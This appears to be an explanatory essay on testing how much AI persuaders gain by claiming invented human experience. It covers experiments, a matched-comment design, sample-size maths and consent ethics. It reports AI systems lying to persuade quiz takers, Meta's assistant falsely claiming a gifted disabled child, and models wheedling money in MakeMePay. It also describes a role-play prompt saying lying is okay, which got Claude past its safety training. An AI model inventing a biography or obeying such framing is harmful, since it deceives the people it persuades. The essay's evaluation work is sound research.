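The AI's lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers. It may have been better at lying, but it also had less room to gain a lead when arguing for right answers, because most people chose those when a persuader recommended them. After the researchers dropped the 12 easiest questions, the AI led by 2.7 points for right answers and 9.7 for wrong ones, so easy questions don't explain the whole difference.

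The AI probably didn't win by passing as a person with relevant experience. About 91% of the people who talked to it recognised it as an AI, so few would have believed that it had visited Vanuatu. But 51% of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI, which may have reduced the credibility that human persuaders gained from real experience.

The contest was still uneven in other ways. In the messages that Schoenegger and colleagues analysed, the AI wrote more than five times as much text as the humans, for almost the same number of quiz takers. They print the model's prompt, which told it that lying was fine, but not the instructions they gave the human persuaders. They asked the humans to mislead people, but it's unclear whether the humans felt free to make up a past. The paper also doesn't report how often either side made one up.

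Claimed lived experience is of little use in persuading people on a trivia quiz. People have few reasons to defend a belief about the capital of Vanuatu, while a poster on r/ChangeMyView who opposes longer shelter stays may have held that view for years.

### When the model declines to lie

A test can also understate how persuasive a model is. If the model refuses to invent a shelter worker's experience, its score leaves out the persuasive effect of such a story, which a determined misuser could still get the model to write.

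Complete refusals are easy to notice. The released version of o1 refused to write political persuasion, so OpenAI left it out of the comparison of political messages and reported results for a version without safety training. People preferred that version's messages to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time.

A partial refusal is easier to miss. A model might write the requested essay on shelters but leave out the invented job, and the evaluator would see an ordinary answer with a slightly lower score. In tests of biological knowledge, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives an upper limit on what the model can do, according to a passage from the GPT-6 Astra card quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. That works for questions with right answers, but a persuasive message has no such maximum, and nobody knows how many points the invented job would have added.

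Misusers may not need much skill to get a model to lie. Schoenegger and colleagues told Claude that the quiz was a role-playing game and that "it is okay to provide non-factual information and lie to your partner". Despite its safety training, Claude then misled people more effectively than paid humans did. The Zurich team's prompt worked in much the same way.

Someone could also train a model further on persuasive comments, as the Zurich team did for one of its conditions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained in Fortune that the company's 2025 framework no longer requires safety tests of models after this kind of training. A released model that never claims a human past could therefore pass its tests, and a modified copy could still make such claims freely.

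### When honesty looks like a loss of skill

Evaluators also compare each model with the one before it. Suppose an older model changes readers' attitudes by 13 points, of which 5 depend on an invented job. Its successor has had more honesty training and never claims a job, but its better arguments move readers by 10 points. The total has fallen by 3 points, even though the effect of the arguments has risen from 8 points to 10. An evaluator who looks only at the totals will conclude that the new model is less capable, and may relax safeguards when its arguments have become more effective.

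Safety training can change a model's MakeMePay score. OpenAI found that it significantly reduced both the number of payments and the amount of money that o1-mini and o1-preview extracted. With safety training, o1 received payments in 27% of conversations, compared with 24% for the version without it, but collected less money overall. Evaluators therefore can't correct for safety training by adding a fixed number of points. OpenAI also doesn't report which lies the models stopped telling, so the reductions might reflect fewer invented identities, more refusals or gentler requests for money.

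Persuasion scores can also shift without any evidence that a model's skill has changed. In the o1 card, people preferred o1's political messages to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time. In the o3-mini card, the figure for o1 was 53.3%, which moved it from slightly worse than GPT-4o to slightly better. OpenAI compared models with the latest version of GPT-4o, which may have changed between the two cards, and it doesn't specify which version of o1 the second figure describes.

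### What models can do and what they do unasked

These errors come partly from confusing capability, which is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to, with propensity, which is what it tends to do without such pressure. People worried about propaganda need to know how well a model can play an invented witness, while those worried about ordinary chatbot users need to know how often it does so without being asked.

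In a well-known case of the second kind, Meta's AI assistant joined a discussion in a private Facebook group for New York parents in April 2024. A parent had asked about schooling for a child who was both gifted and disabled. The Associated Press reported that the assistant claimed to have such a child too, in the city's programme for gifted pupils. When group members challenged it, it apologised and said it had no experiences or children.

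Nobody appears to have told the assistant to persuade anyone or to pose as a parent. But the person asking the question wanted to hear parents' experiences, and a model trained to continue human conversations could easily answer as a parent would. The reply carried Meta AI's name, so readers could see the claim was absurd. The same words from an anonymous account would have looked like useful advice from someone who knew the school.

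There is no good estimate of how often models make such claims without being asked. Chen's rates come from conversations that invited the model to talk about itself or to answer a story with one of its own. Akpinar and colleagues found few such claims in collections closer to ordinary use, but most of those users presumably weren't asking for persuasion. A model instructed to win an argument could make such claims much more often, even if nobody mentions personal stories, because an invented experience might help it win.

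A low rate of invented experience is weak evidence about a model's capability, because one line in a prompt can produce or remove the behaviour. A high rate also doesn't show that the claims persuade people, since constant mentions of imaginary children, for example, may annoy them instead. Google DeepMind found that how often its model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

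### Judges and listeners that are models

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so evaluators sometimes have a model judge the messages or play the listener. Neither method seems reliable for measuring how much a speaker's claimed experience persuades people.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested eight models as judges of old r/ChangeMyView replies. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had won a delta and one that had not. Each model played the poster and decided, one reply at a time, whether the reply would have changed its view. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

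The researchers also had another model label each reply by whether it appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. Appeals to credibility included citing personal experience, professional expertise or authorities.

| Appeals in the reply | Replies that won a delta | Replies the models accepted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Credibility and emotion | 42.9% | 49.1% |
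| Reason, credibility and emotion | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Chen, Chen and Li conclude that models give too much weight to credibility and too little to emotion, but their evidence is limited. Each of the first three rows covers fewer than 2% of the replies, and only about a dozen replies relied on credibility alone. The 9-point gap in the last row is more reliable because it covers about 900 replies, but those replies combined all three appeals, so a model might have overrated them for a reason other than credibility.

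If the conclusion is right, a model judge would overrate a persuader that claims to work in a shelter. The model that chose among the Zurich team's drafts could have had the same bias towards invented experience. But the credibility label also covers studies by respected institutions, so the bias might have favoured drafts with citations instead.

The wording of the judge's instructions also strongly affects its verdicts. When the researchers asked the models to act as outside observers and predict the poster's reaction, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's wrong acceptances fell from 37.6% of cases to 8.6%, while its wrong rejections rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. An evaluator could therefore make the same persuader look strong or weak by changing the judge's role.

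Simulated listeners, which take part in the conversation themselves, have a similar weakness. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested chatbots and written statements encouraging environmentally friendly living on three groups of about 1,200 each: real Americans, models imitating those same people, and models playing invented people. The models' stated positions shifted significantly, while the real people's barely moved. The models imitating real people came closer to the human results than those playing invented people, but still exaggerated the effect.

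Doudkin and colleagues varied the persuasion strategy and the degree of personalisation, not who the speaker claimed to be, so their study doesn't show in which direction simulated listeners would misjudge a speaker's standing. There are reasons to expect errors in both directions. Models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, which Chen, Chen and Li suggest is why models gave in more easily when playing the poster. A simulated listener might therefore accept a false biography that a person would question. But a person may hesitate to contradict a self-described rape survivor out of tact, or feel a bond with someone from the same town, and a model may not reproduce either reaction.

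In MakeMePay, one model tries to persuade another to give it money and is free to lie. Before safety training, o3-mini got GPT-4o to pay in 79% of conversations, though it collected only 9% of the money available, or about $11 per payment. OpenAI reports no version of the game with human targets, so it's unclear whether the stories that worked on GPT-4o would have fooled a person.

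## A test that separates standing from argument

Researchers could measure what standing adds by showing thousands of people the same argument and changing only what the writer claims to be. The shelter example is unsuitable for this, because its first-person version would pretend to come from a victim of abuse. Suppose instead that the argument is for running city buses all night, and that every version appears as a forum comment under an ordinary username. Each comment gives the argument and then adds one of the following, with invented details:

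| Version | What the comment adds |
|---|---|
| No details | Nothing about any person |
| Identity only | "I clean offices at night." |
| First-person story | "I was one of 20 office cleaners whose shift began ending at 2 a.m., after the last bus. I walked an hour home every night. Within six weeks nine of us had quit, and I was one of them." |
| Third-person story | "Maria was one of 20 office cleaners whose shift began ending at 2 a.m., after the last bus. She walked an hour home every night. Within six weeks nine of them had quit, and Maria was one of them." |
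| Statistic | "Of 20 office cleaners whose shift began ending at 2 a.m., after the last bus, nine quit within six weeks. The walk home took up to an hour." |

Comparing the first-person and third-person stories isolates the standing that comes from lived experience, because the events and figures are the same. Comparing the identity-only version with the no-details version shows what a claimed job adds without a story. Comparing the third-person story with the statistic isolates the effect of narrative, and comparing the statistic with the no-details version isolates the effect of information. Both stories mention that nine of 20 cleaners quit, since otherwise the statistic would contain more information than the stories.

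The word "I" also gives the writer a shared identity with readers who work nights. Researchers should therefore ask everyone about their work beforehand and check whether the gap is larger among night workers. The username helps make every version seem written by a human. Researchers could add a sentence of neutral background to the shorter versions to match the length of the others, because readers may mistake a longer argument for a stronger one.

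Having a model write 100 comments with invented lives and 100 without would be easier, but it would not isolate the effect of the invented lives, because the comments that include them might also be more emotional or contain fewer facts. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that have some feature from the effect of the feature itself with the rest of the text held fixed. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) also warns that changing one feature of a text can change its topic and meaning.

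The matched stories avoid a problem that makes statistical correction a poor substitute for matched texts. Researchers can correct for differences between texts by controlling for an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) explains that a detailed embedding also records whether the feature being studied is present, so controlling for it leaves no comparable texts with and without the feature. A crude embedding misses other differences between the texts.

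### Strong and weak arguments

Each of the five versions should appear with a strong argument and with a weak one, making ten kinds of comment. The strong argument might use how full the buses were in a trial of night services and how many night workers have no car. The weak one might use the year the bus company was founded and the number of other cities with night buses. Each contains two checkable facts, so the arguments differ in quality but not in information density.

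A positive interaction would mean that claimed experience adds more to the strong argument than to the weak one. A negative interaction would mean that it mainly makes up for bad reasons, as a human label seemed to do for fallacious comments.

Researchers would also want the average effect of standing across both arguments. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) calls an effect averaged over a text's other features an average marginal component effect. This average depends on the mixture of texts. If real AI persuaders rarely argue badly, an average that gives the weak argument half the weight will be a poor estimate of the effect of standing for them.

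An eleventh group should read something unrelated. Without it, researchers could compare the ten comments with one another but couldn't tell how much of the total persuasive effect comes from standing.

### Checking what readers noticed and believed

After measuring attitudes, researchers should ask participants what the writer does for a living and how likely it is that the writer told the truth about it. Asking earlier could make people suspicious. Researchers should ask every group about the job, because some people remember things they never saw. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 97.8% of people who had seen an AI label on its own recalled it, but so did 29.5% of people who had seen no label.

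A general question about honesty would be too vague. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The main analysis should include readers who say they doubted the writer's claimed job, since dropping them would leave an unusually trusting group.

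People other than the readers should rate the arguments, with all information about the writer removed, because the readers' own ratings would reflect their view of the speaker as well as the argument. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, participants rated personal stories as the most persuasive of the chatbot's strategies, although their opinions barely changed. The raters should judge how well the reasons support the conclusion. If they judged only how convincing the arguments felt, "strong" would again mean little more than "persuasive".

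### How many people the test needs

The two stories alone, each paired with a strong and a weak argument, form a two-by-two design with four groups, or cells. Researchers measure attitudes on a 100-point scale before and after people read the comment. The residual standard deviation, σ, describes how much final attitudes vary after allowing for initial ones. A value of 20 is realistic, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's published confidence intervals imply about 19.5.

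With n people in each cell, the main effect of standing has a standard error of σ/√n. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it is noisier, with a standard error of 2σ/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect δ with a 5% test, that effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for n gives:

Main effect: n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Interaction: n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

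Detecting a main effect of 2 points requires about 785 people per cell, or 3,140 in total. Detecting an interaction of 2 points requires about 3,140 per cell, or 12,560 in total.

Two points is a sensible target. A single AI message shifted attitudes by 6 to 7 points in the *Science* experiments, so 2 points would be about a third of the effect. A much smaller contribution could be real but wouldn't explain much of AI's persuasiveness.

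Interactions may well be smaller than main effects. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman treats half the size of the main effect as a reasonable default. Detecting a 1-point interaction would require about 12,560 people per cell, or roughly 50,000 in total. A study just large enough to detect the 2-point main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it did find a significant interaction, its estimate would on average be more than three times the true size.

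The ten kinds of comment don't need equally large groups. Researchers could put 3,140 people in each of the four story cells and 785 in each of the other six and in the group that reads something unrelated, for a total of 18,055. At £12 an hour for a ten-minute survey, paying participants would cost about £36,000. Without measuring initial attitudes, the test would need about 1.8 times as many people, because final attitudes alone had a standard deviation of 27 points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

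The number of issues limits the test's precision. If the benefit of standing varies between issues with a standard deviation of 2 points, testing ten issues adds 2/√10 = 0.63 points of uncertainty, however many people take part. That would raise the standard error of the main effect from 0.71 to 0.95, and the test would fall short of 80% power. With 40 issues, the standard error would be 0.78. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used 60 issues, but chose ones on which AI had already been persuasive. A test of standing should also include issues on which AI had not been persuasive.

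### Why conversations are harder

In a conversation, researchers control only the beginning. Someone who thinks they are chatting with a night cleaner may ask about the job, tell a story of their own or politely keep an objection to themselves. The model responds to whatever they write, so people in different groups soon read different arguments. The final difference between groups still measures the persona's overall effect, but it no longer isolates the effect of standing.

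Participants can also influence the model. When people told personal stories in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot moved towards their position 40% of the time. One participant's account of community service led it to soften its position in an argument about volunteering. If a sympathetic persona draws out more of these stories, the model may make a weaker case.

One partial remedy is to hide the persona from the model. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr displayed their disclosures on the survey page, and the server running the chatbot received no information about who had seen which one. A profile card beside the chat could present a night cleaner persona in the same way. But a participant who asked about the job would get an unconvincing answer, because the model would have no information about the persona.

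Researchers can also keep the length of the model's messages equal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed instructions about length only loosely, so they reset the target each day:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the desired average, p is the share of the data already collected and M is the average length so far. If the desired average is 51 words and the model has averaged 61 halfway through, the new target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. This would prevent a gap in length like the one between Nicole and Claude, but messages of equal length can still contain different arguments.

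Adjusting afterwards for the number of claims in each conversation can mislead, because the persona may have changed that number. It is safer to measure attitudes after the model's first message, which researchers can write in advance, and again at the end. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* also cites work by Nakamura and Imai on estimating the effects of sequences of text features, which might eventually separate the effects of individual turns in a conversation.

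Each combination of persona and issue also needs a trial run. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their chatbot, it refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten attempts, and they had to reword the policy.

### Consent and deception

*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) quotes the American Psychological Association's rules, which allow researchers to deceive participants only when the study's value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. The rules forbid deception that researchers can reasonably expect to cause severe emotional distress. They also require researchers to explain the deception as early as feasible and to let participants withdraw their data.

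Part of this test can be done honestly. A real night cleaner could write the first-person story and approve the other versions, so that every comment was true. The cleaner would also have to be willing to make the weak argument. Readers who believe a claim should respond the same way whether or not it is true, so this would measure the effect of standing without fabricating it. False biographies are needed only to test how well a model invents people.

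For that test, Miller and colleagues recommend what they call authorised deception. Their sample consent form tells people that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that an ethics committee has confirmed that the form accurately describes the major risks, and that they will receive an explanation at the end. US rules encourage something similar by exempting some low-risk behavioural studies from full ethics review. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* says a deceptive study qualifies only if participants agree beforehand that they will be unaware of its purpose or misled about it.

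Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* says that participants also shouldn't be misled about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Researchers can check this by describing the whole study, including the lie, to a separate group and asking whether they would join. Athabasca University's *Principle E* suggests that the study shouldn't go ahead if more than perhaps 5% of them would refuse.

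The test should avoid invented trauma. Some readers will have suffered the same thing, and learning that a researcher or a model made up the account could hurt them. So the test can't measure the effect of the most disturbing claims on Reddit, such as those of the supposed rape survivor, and those claims may also have been among the most persuasive.

Inventing the issue as well as the speaker would reduce the risk further. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) had an assistant argue that experts had exaggerated a flood risk in a fictional city, so the argument targeted no real-world belief. But a speaker's credibility has the most influence on people who have no opinion yet, and nobody has an opinion about a fictional city, so such a test would probably overstate how much standing matters on familiar issues.

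### Debriefing and measuring again

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a good model for debriefing. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for it and could make up evidence. They then read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. A fresh copy of a model then corrected the false claims in a second conversation, and the researchers measured belief a third time.

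In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 and then fell by 19.2, ending 5.8 points below where it began. Ending lower is welcome when the belief is a false conspiracy theory, but a debriefing that leaves people more hostile to a policy like night buses than they were before has influenced them too. The debriefing should reveal that the cleaner was invented and correct any false facts, without arguing against the policy. A third measurement would show whether attitudes had returned to where they started.

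A delayed follow-up complicates debriefing because researchers want to know how long the effect lasts, while participants deserve the truth promptly. Under the psychologists' rules, researchers should preferably debrief people as soon as their participation ends, and no later than the end of data collection. Researchers could debrief most people immediately and a smaller, randomly chosen group after a second survey two weeks later. The consent form would mention the possible delay, and researchers would message the explanation to anyone who skipped the second survey.

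Waiting much longer would make the effect too small to measure. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a 2-point effect of standing shrank in the same proportion, to about 0.3 points, detecting it would take 46 times as many people.

### Whether consent spoils the test

People who have agreed to be deceived may doubt whatever they read, including the cleaner's biography. If so, the test would underestimate how much an invented biography persuades unsuspecting readers.

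The few direct tests of such notices are reassuring. Miller and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wiener and Erker had 68 students judge responsibility in a real rape case. Half had read in the consent form that they might be "purposefully misinformed", and this made no difference to their judgements. A later randomised experiment on pain, *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, found that such a notice did not weaken the placebo effect or make people less willing to take part. But 68 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, psychology students may expect deception anyway, and believing that a cream relieves pain is different from believing a stranger's life story.

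Other experiments show that AI can still persuade people who have been given a general notice. Jones and colleagues told participants that the study would involve some deception. When participants received no feedback on their answers, an AI adviser that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. Costello and colleagues' consent form warned that information might not be accurate, and the AI still increased belief in conspiracy theories. Neither team randomly assigned the notice, so the effects might have been larger without it.

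Warnings about the persuader itself threaten the test more. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, telling people about a chatbot's persuasive goal and instructions halved its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning just before a conversation can make people harder to persuade. A consent form should therefore say that some details in the study may be false, without mentioning AI or invented biographies, and people should read it well before the comment. Athabasca University describes an option that leaves more time, which is to tell students when they join a pool of volunteers that some studies involve deception.

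Researchers could also measure how much suspicion the notice about deception causes. With an ethics committee's approval, they could randomly give some people a form that says only that they will learn the study's full purpose at the end. If 80% of these people believed the cleaner's claim, compared with 60% of those who had read the notice, about 80 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If standing works only on readers who believe the claim, its effect would be a quarter smaller with the notice, and the researchers could correct for that.

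### What an evaluator should report

A developer testing a new model could report two scores, one with invented biography forbidden and one with it permitted. Human persuaders should work under the same two rules, with the same freedom to lie and a reward for success. Suppose the average changes in attitude, in points, were:

| Rule | AI | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Invented biography forbidden | 7 | 4 |
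| Invented biography permitted | 9 | 5 |

Permission to invent adds 2 points for the AI and 1 for the humans. If each average has a standard error of 0.6, the difference between these gains is 1 point with a 95% interval of −1.4 to 3.4, which is too wide to show which side gains more. The AI's gain is statistically significant (0.3 to 3.7) and the humans' gain is not (−0.7 to 2.7), but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that lying helps AI more than it helps people. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistake as a common one. An evaluator should publish the interval for the difference along with the four scores.

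The first rule also treats people and models differently, because people can still mention real experiences. Adding a condition that bars everyone from mentioning personal experience would show how much doing so helps people.

Evaluators should assign the rules at random. Costello and colleagues tested the same standard version of GPT-4o in separate experiments, with and without permission to make up evidence. Conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory raised belief by 11.9 points when the model had permission and by 4.6 points when it had to be truthful. The groups took part at different times, so other differences between them might explain some of the gap.

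The lower score also included refusals. The truthful model failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of conversations, and in those belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as when it was allowed to invent. An evaluator should therefore report scores with and without refusals, and how often the model invented a personal history both when allowed to and when forbidden to.

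The gap between the permitted and forbidden scores shows how much persuasiveness someone using the model gains by letting it claim lived experience. It doesn't isolate the effect of standing, because the model may also find better evidence when it can't claim to be a night cleaner, or neglect its argument when it can. The fixed comments are still needed to measure how much the claimed experience itself persuades readers.
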